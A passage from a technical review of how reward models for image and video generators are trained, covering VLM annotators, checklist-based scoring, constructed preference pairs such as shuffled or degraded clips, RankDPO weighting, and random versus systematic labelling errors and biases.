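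Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with VideoPrefer. GPT-4V rated VideoPrefer's clips one at a time on a written scale, whereas GPT-4o compared two sets of frames in one request. Wu and colleagues tested a similar choice on 1,500 samples of human image preferences and found that GPT-4V matched people more often when it scored the images than when it ranked them directly. The questions also differed, since GPT-4V's 69.65% covers only the match between clip and prompt, while the crowdworkers also considered physical correctness and appearance.

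Dai and colleagues compared labels but did not train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels. A large number of noisy labels can still be useful if their errors are random, but not if the errors are all biased in the same direction.

A VLM may also give better labels when asked a narrower question. In *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, Furuta and colleagues (2024) prompted VLMs to focus on how objects interact in a clip, and used the feedback to fine-tune a video generator. They compared this feedback with rewards from existing metrics of prompt fit, human preference and amount of motion. A high motion score gives little indication of whether a hand has picked up a cup, so a targeted question can supply information that these metrics lack. In the paper's examples, untuned generators struggle with multi-step interactions, newly appearing objects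 and positions in three-dimensional space. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning helped with these faults.

### Learning from the annotator's reasoning

Some newer reward models learn the annotator's reasoning as well as its verdict. One is UnifiedReward-Flex, introduced in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026). It compares two outputs for the same prompt and writes an analysis before naming a winner. For images, the analysis always covers fit to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics, with more specific criteria under each that vary with the prompt. The model can also add another heading. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a creature from East Asian legend, it added "Narrative & Interaction". Without such a criterion, a well-painted image of the two figures could win even if it didn't show the healing.

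To teach this behaviour, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write reasoning traces for 45,000 image pairs and 45,000 video pairs. They then trained an existing reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, to reproduce the traces word by word. The pairs came from human preference datasets, but at this stage the model learns to copy both GPT-5.2's reasoning and its verdicts.

A later stage uses the human labels for pairs held back from the original 100,000. The model writes two analyses of the same pair. If only one names the winner that people chose, training makes that analysis more likely and the other less likely. If both are right, GPT-5.2 chooses the one with better reasoning and people verify its choice. If both are wrong, the researchers discard them.

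The table gives the percentage of human preferences that the model predicted correctly before and after each stage.

| Version | GenAI-Bench, images | MMRB2, images | GenAI-Bench, video | MJ-Bench, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.3 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| After the GPT-5.2 traces | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| After the stage with human labels | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

Training on the 90,000 traces alone made the model slightly less accurate on three of the four benchmarks. It became more accurate than it was at the start on all four only after the stage that used human labels. GPT-5.2 also contributed to that stage, since leaving out the cases where both analyses were right lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The traces may still have been necessary, because they taught the model to vary its criteria. Testing this would require training a version on the human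 labels without the traces.

### Checking before scoring

A long analysis can still overlook a fault, or justify a score that the annotator would have given without it. In *FIRM-Video* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues address this by having the annotator answer specific questions and calculating most of the scores from the answers. The 29,348 clips came from two human preference datasets, but models rated each clip on three dimensions and explained each rating, which gives 88,044 training examples.

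For instruction following, a text model, Qwen3-32B, breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance from 1 to 5. A proprietary VLM, which the paper does not name, answers the questions from the frames and cites visual evidence. Anything it can't verify counts as a no. If m_i is the importance of question i and z_i is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the score is

s = Σ m_i z_i / Σ m_i.

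Fixed thresholds then convert s to a rating from 1 to 5. Suppose a prompt asks for a kite over a beach (importance 5), rising (3), at dusk (2). A clip that gets everything right except the dusk scores 8/10, or 0.8. Its rating is 3, because a 4 requires at least 0.85 and a 5 requires every answer to be yes. The same clip would probably get a 4 on VideoPrefer's scale because the deviation is minor, so ratings from the two datasets aren't interchangeable.

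World coherence covers physical and common-sense errors, which prompts rarely mention. A large VLM therefore lists the objects and actions in the clip without being given the prompt. Qwen3-32B then writes questions about each item, such as whether an object keeps its shape, and uses the prompt only to avoid penalising intended fantasy. The proprietary VLM answers the questions. Each item's score is the share of its questions that reveal no fault, and the clip's score is the average of the item scores, weighted by importance. Scoring by item keeps a crowded scene from scoring lower merely because it leads to more questions.

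For perceptual quality, which includes blur and flicker, the proprietary VLM uses a fixed list of common defects and assigns a rating directly instead of through a formula. It gave 62.5% of clips a rating of 4.

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on 250 other clips that human experts had rated from 1 to 5. The procedure's ratings were off by 0.73 points on average, compared with 1.08 for GPT-5 when asked for a rating directly. Most of the difference came from world coherence, where the average error was 0.80 for the procedure and 1.66 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was slightly better on instruction following, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 0.68. The checklists seem to help most when the annotator has to search for faults that the prompt does not suggest.

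The procedure is too slow to run on every output, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on its results. This model writes a short analysis and a rating in one pass, without making a checklist. Its average error was 0.78, so it kept most of the procedure's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used it to train a generator.

### Order, frames and ties

An annotator that receives several candidates in one request may favour one position, such as the first. For VisionPrefer, GPT-4V received four images at a time, and most of the instructions said that the order had nothing to do with the rating, but such an instruction may not remove the bias. Wang and colleagues put the two candidates in random order when they tested their reward model. This prevents position bias from systematically favouring one generator, but it leaves errors in individual labels. If an annotator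 always picks the first clip when two are close in quality, random ordering makes its labels for those pairs random.

Researchers can detect pairs whose verdict depends on order by asking the model twice, with the order reversed the second time, and can then treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of requests. VideoPrefer's instructions avoid the problem by presenting one clip per request. None of these papers measures how strongly order affects the verdicts, so the benefit of each remedy is uncertain.

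Random variation between requests is easier to reduce. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's ratings were more accurate and more consistent when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, was set low.

Sampling only a few frames can hide faults in motion, but adding frames doesn't always help. GPT-4V accepted at most ten images. When Wu and colleagues gave it four, six, eight or ten frames from a clip, its accuracy was highest at eight and fell at ten, perhaps because the longer input was harder to process. In the SafeSora test, GPT-4o had the same ten-image limit, which had to cover two clips. Rating clips separately allows ten frames for each. The reward model from Zhang and colleagues uses eight frames. In a four-second clip, these are about half a second apart, so the model can miss a brief flicker that it is supposed to penalise. Detecting such brief faults requires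 denser sampling or a separate measurement of change between neighbouring frames.

Whole-number ratings produce many ties. In the perceptual quality ratings from Zhang and colleagues, two clips drawn at random have the same rating 43% of the time, compared with 22% for instruction following. Averaging ratings over several aspects reduces ties. Two ratings from 1 to 5 have nine possible averages, and VisionPrefer's four ratings have 17, although averaging helps less when most images get a 5 on some aspects.

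When ratings are calculated from a checklist, a simpler remedy for ties is to keep the unrounded scores. Instruction-following scores of 0.72 and 0.84 both become a rating of 3, but the original scores still rank the clips. UnifiedReward-Flex avoids ties by always picking a winner, even for pairs that people would call equal. The three-outcome loss that Liu and colleagues used for VideoReward lets a model learn from real ties, whereas VideoRM's training discards them.

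## Preference pairs labelled by the way they are made

Constructed pairs, such as an output and a deliberately damaged copy of it, need no judge, and they make clear which difference each label reflects. Two independently generated clips differ in content, sharpness, motion and much else, so a vote between them doesn't reveal which difference decided it. If two clips differ only in the order of their frames, the label can only reflect frame order.

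*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) pairs each real video with a damaged copy, made by reversing it, shuffling its frames or adding noise. Some kinds of damage make less useful pairs. A video of drifting clouds looks much the same in reverse, so viewers may see nothing wrong with the copy labelled as worse. Added noise is easy to see, but if generators seldom produce it, training a reward model to penalise it helps little.

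### Three conditions and eight interventions

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a good pair. Viewers must be able to see the change and must prefer the original on the altered property (perceptibility). The change must affect only that property (confinement). The worse clip must look like something a generator could have produced (plausibility), because otherwise a reward model can succeed by spotting an unrelated artefact.

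The original clips, called anchors, come from the open video generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. Eight procedures, called interventions, turn an anchor into a worse clip. Some of them reuse the anchor's seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which generation starts. The last column of the table shows how often human raters agreed with the constructed label on 45 test pairs per intervention.

| Intervention | How the worse clip differs | Property | Raters agree |
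|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments of the anchor in a new order | Motion | 100% |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 of the anchor's frames, each held until the next | Motion | 93% |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between frames kept from the anchor | Motion | 100% |
| Attribute Edit | Same seed, but one attribute of the prompt changed or missing | Fit to prompt | 98% |
| Reduced Steps | Same prompt and seed, with 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% |
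| Aligned Weak Gen | A 5-billion-parameter generator continues the anchor's first frame | Overall | 98% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | The same smaller generator works from the prompt alone | Overall | 98% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | A generator with 1.3 billion parameters works from the prompt | Overall | 100% |

In Temporal Shuffle, a program puts an anchor's six segments in a random order in which none keeps its original place, such as 3, 1, 2, 6, 4, 5. An anchor has 81 frames at 16 frames per second, so it lasts about five seconds and each segment lasts a little under one second. Suppose the anchor shows a man lifting a cup in segments 1 and 2, drinking in 3 and 4, and putting the cup down in 5 and 6. The new clip starts with him drinking, jumps back to him lifting the cup from the table, and later shows him putting it down just before he drinks again. Every frame comes from the anchor, so both clips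 have the same sharpness, colours and content, and the anchor is labelled better on motion.

Shuffling a nearly still scene would change almost nothing, so Li and colleagues measured how much the pixels change between sampled frames and used only clips with a lot of movement. This rule kept 23% of the anchors in their training data.

Attribute Edit makes the losing clip from a prompt with a changed attribute, so the clip doesn't match the original prompt. If the original prompt asks for a red kite, the generator renders the losing clip from a prompt that asks for a blue one. The reward model scores both clips against the original prompt. The blue kite may look just as good, so the label shows only which clip fits the prompt better.

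The three interventions that switch to a weaker generator don't limit the difference within a pair to one aspect of quality. A smaller generator can be worse at motion, detail and following the prompt all at once, so these pairs get an overall label. They resemble the pairs in ordinary preference datasets.

### How well the pairs meet the conditions

Raters agreed with the constructed label on 347 of 360 pairs. Agreement was lowest for Reduced Steps, where they confirmed about five labels in six. Raters also called a tie on all 64 control pairs, which had the same clip on both sides. VideoReward, the best existing reward model, chose correctly on only 60.8% of the Temporal Shuffle pairs.

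Confinement to one property is harder to check because viewers don't fully separate properties. When raters judged the visual quality of whole Motion Re-gen clips, they preferred the anchor in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they saw only still frames from 17 such pairs, they never preferred the anchor. Unnatural movement evidently made the other clips look worse, even though their individual frames were just as good. In a larger test of 45 pairs of stills, raters called 41 equal and split three to one on the rest. The same effect probably influences human-labelled datasets such as VideoReward's, in which annotators rate visual quality and motion separately.

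Li and colleagues report no comparable test of plausibility. A shuffled clip can contain up to five abrupt jumps, and generators probably rarely make jumps at such regular intervals. A reward model could learn to detect the jumps without learning anything about the order of events.

Researchers can control how hard the pairs are to judge. When Li and colleagues reduced the denoising steps for the losing clip from 16 to 8, accuracy rose by 7 to 14 points for eight of nine existing reward models. Pairs with obvious damage are easy to label correctly, but they teach a reward model little about the small differences between good clips.

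### A reward model without human preference labels

Li and colleagues made 20,000 training pairs with each intervention, 160,000 in all, and trained a reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on them. It uses the same 2-billion-parameter VLM, three markers and loss for ties as VideoReward. VideoReward learned from 182,000 human-labelled triplets, so comparing the two models mainly tests the training pairs, although the clips also came from different generators. A second model, IsoVRM-VR, started as a copy of VideoReward and then trained on the constructed pairs.

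The table gives the percentage of human preferences that each model predicted correctly, leaving out ties. VideoGen-RewardBench accompanied VideoReward, and VBench-2.0 is a newer benchmark for video generators that includes human comparisons.

| Reward model | VBench-2.0 (11,029 pairs) | VideoGen-RewardBench (20,997) | GenAI-Bench (1,270) | MJ-Bench-Video (116) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, human labels | 56.3 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
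| IsoVRM-Q2, constructed pairs | 60.1 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| IsoVRM-VR, both | 63.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 69.0 |

IsoVRM-Q2 beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0 and trailed it on the other three benchmarks. It was no more than two points behind on VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, which is close for a model trained without human preferences. On MJ-Bench-Video it was about five points behind, a difference of six pairs.

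VideoReward may have scored low on VBench-2.0 because it had partly learned which generators tend to win, and what it learned did not carry over to new ones. The benchmark's clips come from four generators, and two of them, Sora and HunyuanVideo, do not appear in VideoReward's training data. VideoReward gave these two a lower win rate than people did, and gave the two familiar generators a higher one. This pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, so it is only suggestive.

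Constructed pairs make that shortcut harder to learn because five of the eight interventions use the same generator for both clips. The model also learned mostly from these five. When Li and colleagues left out the pairs with weaker generators, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the three benchmarks other than VBench-2.0.

On new prompts with the same eight interventions, both IsoVRM models scored at least 99% on six of the interventions, higher than the human raters' agreement on several. The models may have learned to recognise traces that an intervention leaves, so benchmarks with human labels are a better test of whether the training was useful.

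### Generators trained on the new reward models

Li and colleagues then used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to train three copies of the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, each with a different reward model. Raters compared the copies' outputs on 80 prompts, with three rounds of judgements. The last column reports results from VBench-2.0's automatic tests for generators.

| Reward model used in training | Share of human comparisons won | VBench-2.0 score |
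|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | not tested | 47.3 |
| VideoReward | 43.3% | 49.0 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 55.4% | 49.8 |
| IsoVRM-VR | 51.2% | 51.5 |

Raters most often preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2, while the one trained with IsoVRM-VR had the best VBench-2.0 score. Adding human labels therefore improved the benchmark score but not the raters' preference. The preference for the IsoVRM-Q2 generator over the IsoVRM-VR generator could easily be due to chance, since raters chose it in only 131 of 240 direct comparisons.

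The advantage over VideoReward is also modest. The IsoVRM-Q2 generator won 135 of 240 comparisons with the VideoReward generator, which would be a borderline result even if all 240 judgements were independent. They come from only 80 prompts, and the judgements often differed between the three rounds, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18. Since the human comparison left out the original generator, it doesn't show whether people preferred any of the trained versions to the untrained one.

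The choice of generator may have helped the new reward models. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B also produced the losing clips for two of the interventions, so in 40,000 of the 160,000 training pairs, the reward models learned to score its clips below those of a larger related generator. VideoReward was not trained on these pairs. A developer could use such pairs deliberately to bring a small generator closer to a large one, but the benefit might be smaller with an unrelated generator.

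A few of the 18 dimensions in VBench-2.0 account for most of the benchmark gains. On Multi-View Consistency, which tests whether a scene stays consistent as the viewpoint changes, the VideoReward generator scored 33.4 and the other two about 70. Without that dimension, the IsoVRM-Q2 generator's average falls below the VideoReward generator's, at 48.6 against 49.9. The IsoVRM-VR generator still leads by about half a point in the published figures, although the paper says its lead reverses too. Its lead does reverse if the Diversity dimension is also left out.

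The three trained versions of the generator scored between 13.8 and 17.7 on Motion Order Understanding, below the original's 19.9. Judging by its name, this dimension seems the most closely related to Temporal Shuffle. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise frames in the wrong order without making a generator better at putting events in the right order.

### One-word edits and a small output head

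Li, Fan and colleagues apply the same principle to text and still images in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026). They take an image and its caption from the web, then change one fact in a copy of the caption, such as turning a red fence blue. The original caption is labelled as the preferred one. Some rejected captions instead have missing or reordered sentences, end with part of another caption, or describe a different image. A simple program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

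Image pairs come from editing the prompt instead. The image generator Qwen-Image renders the original prompt and the edited one from the same seed, and the image from the original prompt is labelled as preferred. This method also needs no separate labelling step, but rendering 1,212 pairs took five hours of GPU time.

The reward model is a frozen VLM with a very small output head. The VLM processes the image, the prompt and the response to be scored. At one of its middle layers, the researchers average the vectors at the response's positions into a single vector h. The score is

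s = w · h,

where w is the only thing that training changes. With a 2-billion-parameter VLM, w has 2,048 numbers. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In the 4-billion-parameter version, a layer six below the top gave 5.8 points more accuracy than the last layer. The researchers chose the layers using a benchmark with human labels, so people's preferences still had some influence on the design.

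The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, predicted 72.4% of the labels in VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between text responses about images. GPT-4o's published score is 65.8%. On another benchmark, MMRB2, the small head scored 59.9%. The same VLM scored 64.6% when prompted to judge the responses directly, but that method is much slower.

### Why the losing examples determine the reward

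In training, each batch holds eight winning responses and eight losing ones, and the loss compares every winner with every loser. For a winner and a loser from different pairs, the ideal score has the form

s(y) = (1/β) · ln[p(y) / q(y)] + C.

Here p(y) is the probability of response y among the winners for a given image and prompt, q(y) is its probability among the losers, and β and C are constants. A feature that is more common among the winners raises the score, whether or not it is related to quality, while one that is equally common in both groups cancels out.

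Suppose 90% of the captions in a collection are accurate. If the losing caption in each pair comes from another image, 90% of the losers also accurately describe their own images. Accuracy then doesn't distinguish winners from losers, and the score measures only whether a caption is on the right topic. If each loser is instead a copy of the winner with its accuracy reversed, the accurate caption wins 90% of comparisons, and the optimal gap between the two scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, when β is 1. The example is idealised, because changing a word in a false caption rarely makes it true.

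Training results fit this account. When every losing caption came from another image, the reward model reached 99% accuracy on its training task but did slightly worse than an untrained VLM on a human benchmark. For images, training on pairs made with edited prompts gave 56.0% accuracy on MMRB2, compared with 52.7% for pairs made with unrelated pictures. Always guessing the more common answer would give 53.2%. MMRB2 has only 1,000 pairs for this test, so the evidence for images is weak.

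Li, Fan and colleagues also ranked the edits by how much each one lowered CLIP's score for the match between image and caption, then trained one head on the top quarter and another on the bottom quarter. The heads nearly tied on the main categories of one benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed more outside it. The head that scored 72.0% on hallucination (describing something that is not in the image) scored 63.4% on reasoning, while the head that scored 78.4% on hallucination scored 56.8% on reasoning.

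The 6.4-point difference is probably larger than sampling error, since the hallucination test has 749 pairs. It is less clear which feature of the edits caused the difference, because the two groups differ in where the edits fall as well as in how visible they are. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), while the captions average 150 words, so 43% of the edits came too late in the caption for CLIP to detect.

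Even when the captions in a pair differ by a single edited fact, irrelevant features such as length can still affect the score. Both captions had the same length in about two-thirds of the pairs, yet the 2-billion-parameter model gave longer responses lower scores and the 8-billion-parameter model gave them higher scores. The loss also compares each caption with edited captions of other images, and those do differ in length. In one benchmark category where length correlates with the correct answer, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

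### Retraining on the generator's own errors

A head trained on edited captions may still be poor at choosing among a model's real outputs. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this with best-of-n selection, in which a model produces several candidates and the reward model picks one. The heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when they chose among 16 captions that a VLM had written for the same image, their picks contained about as many hallucinations as the VLM's default caption. Real captions differ from each other in many more ways than a single edit.

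The researchers therefore replaced the edited captions with the model's own mistakes. An automatic checker called CHAIR searched the captions for objects that are not in the image. For questions about images, the checker compared the response with the known answer. Each training pair had a correct and an incorrect output for the same prompt.

After training on 3,462 such pairs, the selector chose captions that mentioned an absent object 32% of the time, compared with about 37% for the default captions. The improvement was nearly as large, at 4.1 points, on a captioning task left out of training. The selector's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, even though it chose better captions. However, CHAIR both labelled the training pairs and measured the result, so the gain might not extend to errors it doesn't detect, such as a wrong colour.

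The same approach helped with choosing images. Qwen-Image made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked the objects, their number, colours and positions. A randomly chosen picture passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a head trained on 3,000 pairs of the generator's successes and failures raised this by 5.4 points, and heads trained on edited prompts raised it by 2.5. None of the seven ways tried for training Qwen-Image itself clearly improved its results on the difficult prompts.

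### Real footage and curated samples as winners

Another way to construct pairs is to choose winners better than anything the generator can make. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses real footage as the winners because current generators often distort limbs in complicated movements. If every generated clip of a handshake is badly wrong, choosing the best one teaches the generator little about what a handshake should look like.

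Cheng and colleagues' dataset, RealAction-5K, contains clips of everyday activities from a stock-footage site. A VLM removed poor clips, people checked the rest, and another model wrote captions. For each caption, the generator CogVideoX-5B made three clips from different starting noise, and these became the losers in the preference pairs. The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

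In a user study, people ranked the results of five methods. RealDPO came first for overall quality with 73.3, and LiFT, which uses a reward model trained on human feedback, came second with 67.3. The original generator scored 65.6, and a version trained only to imitate real footage scored 58.2. The contrast with generated clips seems to have helped RealDPO, since imitation alone lowered the score. The paper calls these figures win rates, but they average 65 and ordinary win rates would average 50, so the order is more informative than the numbers.

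Automatic scores support RealDPO less strongly than the user study does. On the paper's own test prompts, a VLM gave RealDPO 91.7% for motion quality, slightly below the 92.0% it gave two methods based on reward models. Cheng and colleagues argue that automatic judges are poor at assessing human movement, so the user study is the main evidence for their method.

*Reg-DPO* (2025) makes the two sides more alike by having the generator recreate a version of each real clip. This avoids manual labelling, which took professional annotators about ten days for 9,788 pairs. The paper presents the large quality gap between the two sides as an advantage because it makes the label reliable. But the gap also makes the pair easy to judge, and a model may learn little from it about choosing between two good generated clips.

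Training a generator directly on pairs of very similar images carries a different risk. DPO lowers the generator's error on the winner and raises it on the loser. If the loser is the winning photograph with its centre blurred, everything outside the blur appears in both images, so DPO both lowers and raises the error there. *DenseDPO* (2025) studies this case with 5,195 photographs and the image generator Flux-dev, and concludes that the increase can outweigh the decrease. The generator then gets worse at the undamaged parts too. A separate reward model is less prone to this because it only has to rank the two images.

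Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, train a reward model, GAN-RM, without matched pairs. It learns to distinguish about 500 curated images from the generator's ordinary outputs. The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to detect the other's outputs. GAN-RM adds a small network to CLIP's image encoder and outputs the probability that an image belongs to the curated set. The generator then makes ten images per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a preference pair for DPO.

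Because there are only five hundred examples, the researchers add some of the generator's own images to the training set. High-scoring images get a label of e^(−αr), where r is an image's rank and α sets how quickly the label falls from 1 towards 0. Low-scoring images get a label of 0. After each round of generator training, the researchers train GAN-RM again on the new outputs, which should be harder to distinguish from the curated images.

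In a study with 14 volunteers and 50 prompts, people preferred the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original 74.4% of the time. The tuned version also scored higher on PickScore and ImageReward than a version trained with DPO on about a million human preferences. With SDXL, a stronger generator, the version trained on human preferences scored higher on both measures. Curated samples may be enough to correct the obvious faults of a weak generator, while a stronger one may benefit more from detailed comparisons.

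### Learning to detect the source

When all the winners come from one source and all the losers from another, a model can separate them without learning what makes an image good. Stock footage, for example, may have a typical colour balance, camera style or compression, and the loss doesn't discourage the model from relying on these features. GAN-RM is especially vulnerable to this because it scores the image without the prompt. A generator could raise its reward by copying the look of the curated set, even if its images don't match the prompt.

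GAN-RM's results show that it learned more than this in ordinary use. When it ranked ten images for the same prompt, the higher-ranked ones also tended to score better on three reward models trained on human preferences. All ten came from the same generator, so source alone couldn't explain the ranking. The safety experiment, which used safe images as the curated set, was less encouraging. The measured probability of inappropriate content from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 42 to 18, but CLIP's score for fit to the prompt also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591. Some loss of fit is unavoidable when a prompt asks for unsafe content, so the figures don't show how much of the fall in fit was harmful.

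Li, Fan and colleagues trained a head with human-written captions as winners and a model's captions of the same images as losers. It scored 36% on a benchmark of human preferences, well below chance, and in best-of-n selection it chose captions with more hallucinations than a random choice would. This is a clear case of source detection, because the head had learned to recognise human-written captions, which did not help when a model had written every candidate.

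Taking both images in a pair from the same source does not guarantee a useful pair. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) trained an image generator on 288 pairs of real and generated images, and separately on 153 pairs in which both images came from the generator. Training on either set slightly lowered the match between image and prompt, though both datasets are small.

Pairs from stronger and weaker generators have a milder version of the same risk, because each generator leaves its own traces. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which studies language models, argues that irrelevant features are more likely to enter the training signal when the data come from only a few pairs of models. The generator substitutions in IsoVRBench use one stronger generator and two weaker ones, all from the Wan family. If both winners and losers came from a wider range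 of generators, any one generator's traces would predict the label less reliably.

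## Labels from existing reward models, and how their errors are corrected

Constructed pairs train a model only on the differences that researchers build into them, but a trained reward model can label any two outputs. How much its labeling errors matter depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

### From five scores to a ranking

Karthik and colleagues used a method called RankDPO to train generators on Syn-Pic, their dataset with $20 of labels. To build the dataset, four generators (SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade) each made one picture for every prompt, 232,000 pictures in all. Five reward models then scored the pictures. Four of them (HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and MPS) learned from human preferences. The fifth, VQAScore, uses as its score the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

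The five scores have different scales, so the ranking relies on each picture's share of wins. With n reward models and k pictures per prompt, the share for picture i is

φ_i = C_i / (n(k − 1)),

where C_i is the number of comparisons it wins. Here each picture takes part in 15 comparisons. Suppose pictures A, B, C and D win 13, 9, 6 and 2 of them. Their values of φ are 0.87, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.13, and their ranks τ run from 1 to 4.

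RankDPO then gives each pair of pictures a weight:

Δ_ij = |2^φ_i − 2^φ_j| · |1/ln(1 + τ_i) − 1/ln(1 + τ_j)|.

The first factor grows with the gap in wins, and the second is larger for pairs that include a picture near the top. In the example, A against B has a weight of 0.164 and C against D only 0.022, although the gap is four wins in both pairs. The three pairs that include A account for 86% of the total weight, so a mistake about which picture should be first matters far more than a mistake lower down.

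The weights go into the loss for DPO, which trains the generator directly on pairs. Let s_i be the generator's error in predicting the noise in a noisy copy of picture i, minus the error of a frozen copy of the original generator. The loss is

L = −Σ Δ_ij ln σ(−β(s_i − s_j)),

summed over all pairs in which i ranks above j. The constant β controls how far the generator may drift from the original. The loss falls when the generator improves more on the higher-ranked picture than on the lower-ranked one.

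Counting wins treats narrow and wide wins the same. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, keep the margins by averaging win probabilities. They generate 16 pictures per prompt and give picture i the average of σ(r_i − r_j) over the other 15, where r is the reward model's score. A lead of 0.1 adds 0.52 to the sum behind that average and a lead of 3 adds 0.95, while a count would add 1 for each.

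### One labeller against five

RankDPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.61 on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the contents of each picture. It also raised SD3-Medium's score from 0.70 to 0.74, even though that model's developers had already tuned it on 3 million human preferences.

Karthik and colleagues also trained SDXL with different labels and tested it on DPG-Bench, a set of prompts that average 67 words. In the table, prompt following is the percentage of questions about the prompt that a separate model answers correctly from the picture. Q-Align, a VLM trained to judge how pictures look, rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

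| Training of SDXL | Prompt following | VQAScore | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, human labels from Pick-a-Pic | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| DPO, HPSv2.1 alone | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, five reward models | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, five reward models | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, pictures from SDXL only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |

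HPSv2.1 alone improved prompt following about four-fifths as much as all five reward models together, and gave slightly better visual quality. The ranking weights added another 0.4 points to prompt following. A version without the weight's second factor still reached 79.15, so most of this gain came from the first factor.

Training on random labels also raised prompt following by a point. Random labels pick each picture equally often on average, so this gain is either variation between training runs or a side effect of training on these pictures. Differences of less than a point in the table are therefore weak evidence, including the advantage of five labellers over one.

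When all four pictures for a prompt came from SDXL with different seeds, prompt following improved almost as much as when pictures from other generators were included, but visual quality rose only to 0.74. Most of the visual improvement therefore seems to depend on the pictures from other generators.

Pick-a-Pic's pictures are older and smaller, so the row for human labels doesn't show that reward models label better than people. For a closer comparison, Lee and colleagues used PickScore to label new SDXL pictures for the Pick-a-Pic prompts, trained SDXL on the best and worst of each set of 16, and compared this version with one trained on Pick-a-Pic's human votes. The two versions tied on MPS. The version trained on PickScore's labels scored slightly higher on PickScore itself (22.74 against 22.71) and lower on VQAScore (0.825 against 0.834). The two versions were still trained on different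 pictures, but the result suggests that PickScore's labels are about as useful as the human votes it learned from.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that 90% of people prefer picture A to picture B, and that a labeller flips 30% of the labels at random. A gets the winning label when a person prefers A and the label survives, or when a person prefers B and the label flips:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

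A still wins most of the time, so enough labels will give the correct order, but the margin shrinks. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.7. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the win probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, which is 0.4 here. Detecting the preference in a close pair then takes about 1/0.4², or six, times as many labels.

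Now suppose that A has muted colours, B has saturated ones, and the labeller always favours saturated colours. The labeller then picks B every time. Collecting ten thousand labels instead of ten doesn't correct this error, and training on more of them pushes the scores further apart in the wrong direction. These numbers are illustrative, and real labellers make both kinds of error.

Adding labellers reduces only the errors they make independently. If five labellers each err independently on 30% of pairs, a majority vote errs on 16%, but if they all err on the same pairs, the vote still errs on 30%. The small gain in Syn-Pic from using five reward models instead of HPSv2.1 alone is consistent with largely shared errors, though HPSv2.1 may also just be the best of the five.

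There is direct evidence that these reward models share some errors. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 photographs of faces, changing one attribute at a time, such as pale skin or a pointed nose, and measured how the scores changed. Of 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for three of Syn-Pic's labellers: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and MPS (0.49). The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, and Mannering et al. did not test VQAScore. The caption was always "a photo of a face", so attractiveness was not part of the prompt. A vote among these five reward models would probably keep the preference for attractive faces.

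*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for matched pictures that differed in the subject's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White subjects highest. VQAScore ranked White subjects above Black subjects when the prompt was positive and below them when it was negative, so it has a demographic bias even though it learned from no preference data. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used rewards of several types all fail to penalise structural artefacts.

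### Correcting the loss with a few human labels

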